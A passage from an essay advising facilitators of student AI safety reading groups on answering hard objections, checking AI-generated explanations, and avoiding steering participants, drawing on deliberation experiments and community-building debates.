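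This is a second-hand account of one fellowship, and the organisers might remember it differently. Hawking also imagines a sceptical student called Alice, whose facilitators thank her for her concerns and carry on regardless. Alice is hypothetical, but a commenter on the post described a similar experience of their own. The commenter, who was in their fifties and partway through an online introductory programme, had asked why donors should pay for vitamin A supplements that a government was failing to distribute. They reported that when they raised this and other basic questions, there was "no traction or explanation" in discussions.

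One sceptical commenter replied that it is just as easy to imagine an independent-minded student who is drawn to effective altruism, and warned against drawing much from anecdotes. James agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but thought the main cause was lack of time. Organisers have coursework and only a few hours a week for the group, so they find it easier to talk to people who already agree. That seems plausible for alignment groups too. If so, giving facilitators an hour to look things up will help more than encouraging them to be open-minded.

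What the organisers did next seems to have put Hawking's friend off more than the missing answer did. Leo can avoid this by making the assumption explicit. He could write "Assumes AI systems with lasting goals (Maya disagrees)" at the top of the group's shared document, and say that the rest of the session explores what would follow if it were true. He can also point out later claims that depend on it. Maya can then take part without seeming to concede.

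He should also say when he will return to the question, and return to it then even if he has only half an answer. Five minutes at the start of the next meeting would be enough. If he forgets, Maya may be more annoyed than if he had only said "I don't know." If she stops coming, he may never find out why, because participants who leave rarely explain.

### Has anybody answered it?

Leo doesn't know the answer, but that could be because he hasn't studied the question or because nobody has settled it. If a good answer exists, telling Maya that the question is open would misinform her and might suggest that the field had overlooked something obvious. If researchers still disagree, he can't keep a promise to bring her the answer next week.

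During the meeting, the facilitator often cannot tell whether the question is unsettled or has an answer he doesn't know, and he can say so. Afterwards, he should look for a standard reply, and then for anyone who has rejected it. If informed critics have seen the best answer and still disagree, the question is probably unsettled. He may also find that one objection contains several questions, as Maya's does.

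| Question within Maya's objection | Where it stands | What Leo can bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Does the argument need one permanent goal? | There is a good reply: a goal need only last as long as the plan | A short explanation, with an example |
| Can current agents keep to a goal they are given? | Researchers have tested this, with mixed results | One result for each side, with the date and the models tested |
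| Will future models have lasting goals of their own? | Unsettled | The main reasons on each side, and what evidence would change his mind |
| Would a model with lasting goals try to take over? | Disputed, even among people who accept that it has goals | Thorstad's bank robbery example, and the best reply Leo can find |

For the first question, Leo should explain the answer and check that Maya follows it. For the third, he could give the group ten minutes to discuss the evidence, because a participant's view may be as reasonable as his own. He should not pretend that the first question is equally open just to seem balanced.

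An unsettled objection may be the most interesting thing a beginner hears all term. Maya has found, on her own, a question that researchers were still arguing about in 2026. If Leo tells her so and shows her two of the papers, she may want to continue. His answer will be less encouraging if he says the same about every question he cannot answer.

### Preparing for next time

Participants raise some objections repeatedly, so organisers can prepare for them. An alignment group could write a list for its own readings, like the one in McCurdy's facilitator training, with the strongest version of each objection, the best reply and the objector's probable response. The last part matters because a facilitator who knows only one reply will be stuck again once the objector answers it.

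Prepared replies soon go out of date. A list written in late January 2026 might have included *The Hot Mess of AI* but none of the later criticism of it. By June it would also have lacked the results of Ajayi and colleagues. Each entry should have a date, and someone should check the important ones every term. Facilitators should also put the replies in their own words. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from a group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written.

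No list will cover everything, so groups also need a log of open questions. McCurdy suggests that facilitators put tangents aside and return to them after the discussion. This works badly for a hard objection if people have to leave or everyone has forgotten it by then. The log can be a table in the shared document with four columns: the objection in the participant's own words, who will look into it, when they will report back, and what they found. The participant should check the wording, because a facilitator who does not understand an objection may write down an easier one.

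The log also makes better use of an expert's time. Suppose a programme has four groups that each meet for eight weeks and produce a hard objection every other week. That makes 16 objections in a term. If half repeat others and facilitators can answer four more from the readings, four are left for a researcher. At 15 minutes each, they would take an hour, and a doctoral student who has no time to facilitate might well agree to that.

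The organiser should ask the researcher to state both sides and say how confident they are. An expert on the inner workings of language models may not have read the philosophical work on power-seeking, and could give Leo a more convincing bluff. Public discussions can sometimes serve the same purpose for free. In the comments on the critique of *The Hot Mess of AI*, for example, people who appear to be the paper's authors accepted some points and explained what they had measured.

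AI models are the quickest source of help, but facilitators need to check their answers. Participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 said the models sometimes invented explanations, especially for people who had not uploaded the paper. The participants discovered the mistakes only in the session. A facilitator who trusted an invented explanation might pass it on to the whole group, with nobody there to correct it.

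Models have become far more capable since then, and they probably explain most introductory readings better than a near-peer facilitator could. But nobody seems to have measured how often current models misexplain alignment papers, so organisers cannot infer an error rate for 2026 from the 2024 interviews. The dispute over *The Hot Mess of AI* includes both good and bad help from models. The critique's author used Claude Opus 4.5 to write the reply about grammatical English, which is clear and convincing. The same author believed that a language model had written much of the blog post announcing the paper, and that this had contributed to the post's exaggerations.

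Asking a second model is a useful but insufficient check. Alparslan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the same responses showed power-seeking reasoning. The two agreed 69% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, at the stage when such reasoning was most common. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might agree more, but two models can also agree because they share a mistake.

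Leo should not settle Maya's objection by asking a model whether it has goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. The answer shows the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a future agent would do during a long task, particularly if models' preferences change with the setting.

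Leo would do better to upload the paper and ask the model for the strongest case on each side, with the passage that supports each claim. He can then read those passages himself and ask the model to attack his answer as Maya would. This might take him half an hour at home. If someone asks a model during the meeting, the group can look for the supporting passages together and log any claim they cannot find support for.

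## Whether facilitators steer what participants come to believe

A facilitator who backs one side of a question can probably move some participants towards it, even in fifteen minutes. The best evidence comes from an experiment on students choosing their own coursework. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in an alignment group, where facilitators often have a reason to want participants to agree with them.

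A facilitator steers participants if they end up with different opinions than they would have reached with an equally capable facilitator who held other views. Changing someone's mind is not always steering, since a participant who reads a good argument and becomes more worried about AI may simply have learned something.

### Teaching and recruiting

BlueDot Impact wants each facilitator to be a "Career Catalyst, Talent Scout" as well as a discussion leader. It pays $50 for a mentoring call with a standout participant, which also covers introductions afterwards and a short report. BlueDot says these calls "feed directly into our talent pipeline". It does this because participants may go on to shape AI policy, lead safety research or found organisations.

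The payment does not depend on what the participant believes, so a talented sceptic could qualify. But the facilitator decides who stands out, and may easily see participants who agree with them as more perceptive.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative advised other student groups in 2026 to "deliberately identify potential talent in the fellowship" and have experienced organisers spend much of their time with those people. Its organisers argue that their time is limited and that people need frequent contact before they will consider changing careers. They also observe that almost everyone in the group who won a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, showed interest early. But if organisers give the most help to people who show early interest, those people will succeed more often even if others had just as much potential.

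As signs of potential, Georgia Tech's organisers look for reliability, achievements in the person's own field, awareness of uncertainty and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes. Agreement is not among these criteria, so a careful sceptic could meet them all. However, the organisers are changing their curriculum to focus more on strategy and on "motivating AI safety". The second phrase could mean explaining why researchers think the problem matters, or making students want to work on it, and a facilitator needs to know which is meant.

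Leading a discussion and recruiting conflict most when a participant is undecided, like Maya, who doubted that language models have stable goals. Leo should help her make the objection as strong as she can, but because he is also recruiting, he would rather settle it before she loses interest. He also needs some of his participants to come back and facilitate.

### What changed in 2021

EA Cambridge asked participants in its summer 2021 course how their view of the risks from AI had changed. Of those who answered, 42% had become more concerned, 49% had not changed their view, 5% had become less concerned and 4% were unsure. If all 83 respondents answered this question, that is about 35, 41, 4 and 3 people.

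People who had become more concerned said they now understood more ways AI could cause harm, saw few concrete paths to safety, or had realised how few people were working on the problem. Those who had become less concerned felt they understood the subject better, but had also noticed how much researchers disagree. Participants could have learned all of this from the readings without a facilitator.

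A simple model shows what it would take to separate the two influences:

change in a group's average concern = α + β × F.

Here F is how concerned the group's facilitator is, β is how strongly the facilitator's view affects participants, and α is the effect of everything the groups have in common, such as the readings and guest talks. EA Cambridge published only totals for the whole course, and these could be the same whether the readings or the facilitators persuaded participants.

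Results for each group would help show whether facilitators steered participants only if the facilitators had different views. All 28 had volunteered to teach a course on AI safety, so few were probably sceptics. Participants also influenced one another. The lead organiser thought it valuable for them to meet people they liked who took these concerns seriously, so that the ideas no longer seemed like science fiction. It is reasonable to give some weight to what thoughtful people believe, but participants mostly met people who had signed up for a course on the subject.

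A comparison group that only did the reading would at least separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading. The American Institutes for Research, a research nonprofit, ran a trial of this kind on health policy, described in its *Community Forum Deliberative Methods Demonstration*. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) reports that 377 of the 1,338 participants received only the reading materials, while the other 961 took part in one of four kinds of discussion.

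Researchers in New Haven, Connecticut, did this without denying anyone a discussion. They ran a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups with trained moderators and questions experts. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, all 133 participants received briefings on two local issues, airport expansion and sharing tax revenue between towns. The researchers randomly chose which issue each group discussed first and surveyed everyone before the second discussion.

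New Haven residents who discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions of it dramatically, while those who only received the briefing did not. Discussion had less effect on opinions about the airport, which the local newspaper had covered in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven for revenue sharing. Most newcomers to alignment know the subject about as well as New Haven's residents knew revenue sharing, so a discussion could change their opinions a lot. But the New Haven sessions included panels of experts and advocates, so the moderators may not have caused the change.

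A student alignment group could copy this design by having everyone read two texts and having half the discussion groups discuss them in the opposite order. This would show how much discussion changes opinions, but not how much of the change comes from the facilitator.

### Moderators who take sides

To measure a moderator's influence, researchers have to vary the moderator's opinion. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, did so in a politics course at Yale in 2007. The 107 students discussed the course's writing and exam requirements in 24 small groups and then voted in a binding secret ballot. They did not know they were in an experiment.

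A graduate student moderated each group, following a randomly assigned script. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others made three short statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end of a fifteen-minute discussion. They also nodded when students agreed with them and shook their heads when students did not.

| Option the moderator supported | Share choosing it with a neutral moderator | Estimated effect of the moderator's support |
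|---|---|---|
| Three short papers | 83% | Gained 14 points |
| One short paper and one long one | 17% | Gained 20.5 points |
| A midterm and a final on later material | 94% | Gained 6 points |
| One final exam on the whole course | 6% | The other option lost 19.8 points |

Only the effects of supporting an unpopular option were clearly statistically significant, partly because a popular option had little room to gain. The 20.5 points for the long paper amount to six or seven votes among 32 students.

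The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Spada and Vreeland treated each student's decision as independent, even though everyone in a group heard the same moderator. With the same adjustment for grouping as in the 1989 law study, the result for the long paper would be borderline statistically significant. The vote on the exam had a similar result, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same students voted both times.

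The moderators also gave reasons, and those who supported the long paper pointed out that students would need fewer ideas because they could use the short paper as a draft. Students may have changed their minds because this was a good argument, and the experiment could not separate its effect from that of the moderator's endorsement. The moderators still steered the students, since those whose moderator made equally sensible points for the other side voted differently. An alignment facilitator could easily do the same without saying anything false, by answering every doubt about the risks and leaving every exaggeration uncorrected.

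Alignment participants may be easier to influence than the Yale students, who understood their options and cared about them. But the students voted within minutes, while a participant in an introductory fellowship has a week to reconsider. Nobody checked whether the students' new opinions lasted.

Spada and Vreeland also describe a laboratory experiment by Park (2012), in which moderators had more influence when participants thought the moderators were more expert. Replacing a student facilitator with a researcher may therefore lead to more steering as well as better explanations.

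Studies of public deliberation disagree about how much moderators matter. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers assigned discussion leaders at random, some to more than one group, which helped the researchers separate the leaders' influence from the members'. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders explained more than a third of the variation in what groups concluded, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own. But the researchers recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups might have influenced the leaders.

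In Tanzania, by contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators affected the results of a deliberative poll on how to use the country's natural gas. Participants still changed their minds, for example becoming more supportive of selling gas abroad rather than subsidising fuel at home.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of group pressure in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 group-issue pairs. They measured whether opinions within each group converged and whether the group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme. Opinions converged only faintly, and groups became slightly more moderate on average.

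The organisers of these polls try to prevent steering by supplying balanced briefings, inviting experts who disagree and telling moderators to stay neutral. An introductory fellowship often has a reading list by people who worry about AI and a facilitator who shares their concern, so its organisers can't assume they would get the same reassuring results. But facilitators don't have to be passive. An earlier experiment cited by Spada and Vreeland found no robust difference in policy views between participants with active moderators and those with passive ones when neither kind of moderator expressed an opinion.

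### Steering without an opinion

A facilitator can affect a group's conclusions without supporting a side. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a real donation between three charities. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 675 people held some discussions with an AI facilitator and some without. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower than in discussions without a facilitator when the AI followed a set of principles for good discussion, and 3.8 points lower when it mainly summarised.

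Parisi and colleagues suspected, based on the transcripts, that the AI facilitators had repeated unusual proposals, making the proposed numbers seem like natural starting points. This finding is exploratory because they had not predicted which charities would gain or lose. They also did not test human facilitators.

Human facilitators summarise discussions too. Leo could ask someone who disagreed to give the summary, or to correct his, instead of just saying "So we mostly agree that AI would seek power".

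Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, often because it made them feel included, even though it did not even out how much each person contributed. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a facilitator has not steered the group.

In *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, Anicker (2023) argues that researchers should treat deliberative procedures themselves as a way of shaping opinion. In an alignment programme, whoever chooses the readings and writes the questions may have more influence than the person leading the discussion, because a neutral facilitator can't balance a one-sided session plan.

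### Whether student groups reward agreement

Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group, criticised such groups in 2023 in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. In the last week of an introductory fellowship he facilitated, he asked five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety, neither of whom had any background in AI, to apply to conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships. He did not follow up with the other three.

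Banerjee had felt steered himself. He thought people rewarded him socially for saying he cared about AI safety, and when he later expressed doubts, he felt he had to justify himself in a way that believers did not. His caricature of a typical fellowship included a week when participants could say what they thought, but the facilitator answered any criticism with a short lecture defending the movement.

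A group's views can become more uniform through who volunteers to facilitate, even if the facilitators persuade nobody. Suppose half of the participants who finish are convinced by the case for AI risk, and they are three times as likely as the others to volunteer as facilitators. Three quarters of the new facilitators will then be convinced. A newcomer who meets them may conclude that most people who study the subject end up agreeing, even though half did not.

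Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence. He thought that most people who became deeply involved had already held compatible views, and that this mattered more than having a persuasive facilitator. If so, neutral facilitators would change few minds, and organisers should give more attention to whom they follow up with.

The first commenter to reply had felt similar pressure and attributed it to organisers wanting their groups to succeed and finding it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. In 2021, EA Cambridge had asked its facilitators for a count of this kind, of how many of their participants were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* also attributes the pressure to recruit to a belief that the movement lacks talented people.

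The same commenter proposed that AI safety have its own movement, separate from effective altruism. Another worried that this would make both movements less intellectually diverse. Many campuses now have separate alignment groups. Someone who joins one knows what its organisers care about, so nobody can accuse the organisers of hiding their favourite cause behind a general course on doing good. But students who think the risks from AI are exaggerated are less likely to come, so discussions may include nobody who disagrees.

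Funders can also discourage uncritical agreement. Around the time of Banerjee's post, the Centre for Effective Altruism most often declined to support a university group because its organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding the important arguments about them. The Centre's interviewers put several counterarguments to applicants. Student alignment groups could do something similar when choosing facilitators, by asking each candidate for the best argument against a reading they found convincing.

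### How open organisers want to be

At a 2024 workshop, organisers of student alignment groups voted on a list of claims, and some apparently split their votes. They voted 9 to 0.5 for "Advertising should explicitly mention x-risk/catastrophic concerns" ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction), but 8 to 3.5 against "You should be as truthful as possible in your outreach, including being ~doomy".

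The second claim combines two ideas, so a vote against it wasn't necessarily a vote against honesty. An organiser who thinks catastrophe is likely might vote against it because such talk puts people off, which would mean holding something back. Another might think catastrophe is unlikely and vote against it because sounding doomy would be untruthful. A third might object only to the tone. We can't tell from the votes how many organisers held each view, and eight of them wanted to discuss the claim further.

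Two separate questions would have been clearer: whether organisers should ever leave students with a false impression, and whether they should volunteer their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Someone could reasonably answer no to both.

New groups may feel the most pressure to promote themselves. A commenter on *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building* suggested that they might benefit from "overmarketing" until they have at least three seriously committed members. But facilitators have to deal with the results. If a poster promises a course on making AI useful and the third reading is about human extinction, participants may reasonably suspect that the organisers have left out other things too.

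### Reducing steering

Facilitators can disclose their own views to participants. Spada and Vreeland recommend warning people that a moderator may influence them, because earlier research found that a warning helps people resist persuasion. But disclosure alone is not enough to prevent influence, since the Yale moderators told students outright which option was "probably best" and the students still moved towards it.

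Discussions probably work better if participants commit to a view first. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three ways of running a discussion in Geneva about foreigners' political rights. Opinions changed most, and the group had the most influence, when participants did not have to take a position at the start. These participants did not measurably learn anything, so it is hard to attribute their changes of mind to better information.

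An alignment facilitator could start by asking participants to write down their views privately for two minutes. People should find it easier to change their minds later if they have written a view privately than if they have announced it. The facilitator could then wait until near the end of the session to give their own view, their main reason for it, and what would change their mind. Hiding their view for the whole term is less promising, because participants will guess it from what the facilitator nods at.

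Groups can also have someone argue the opposing case. Spada and Vreeland suggest using several moderators with different views, so that their biases offset one another. Programmes with two facilitators per group, such as MAIA's, could pair a worried one with a sceptic. If no sceptic is available, the two could take turns arguing against the week's reading, using a critic's own text, because a weak imitation of a sceptic could make participants more resistant to stronger objections.

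The Yale moderators had their clearest effects when they supported an unpopular option, so facilitators could use their influence to help whichever side has the fewest supporters. A rule about turns may also help. In some Yale groups, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice. This raised the vote for the less popular writing option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said, but had no clear effect in the discussion of exams.

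These measures do little about recruiting, which organisers can separate from facilitating. Facilitators could recruit nobody during the course, and after the last meeting an organiser could offer a career conversation to everyone who finishes. Four groups with five finishers each would need 20 conversations. Georgia Tech's leaders hold about four a week with new people, and at that pace 20 would take five weeks.

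The organiser would lose some of what the facilitator knows about who prepared, listened and reasoned well. The facilitator could pass this on in a short note about each participant, leaving out whether the person agreed with the readings. On a small campus where one student does both jobs, the best available way to separate them is to wait until the course has ended.

Organisers can check whether this is working by recording what participants concluded and which ones they later encouraged. Banerjee helped both people in his group who chose AI safety and none of the other three. This count takes a few minutes, and if the same pattern appears two terms in a row, a good first step is to call the sceptics.
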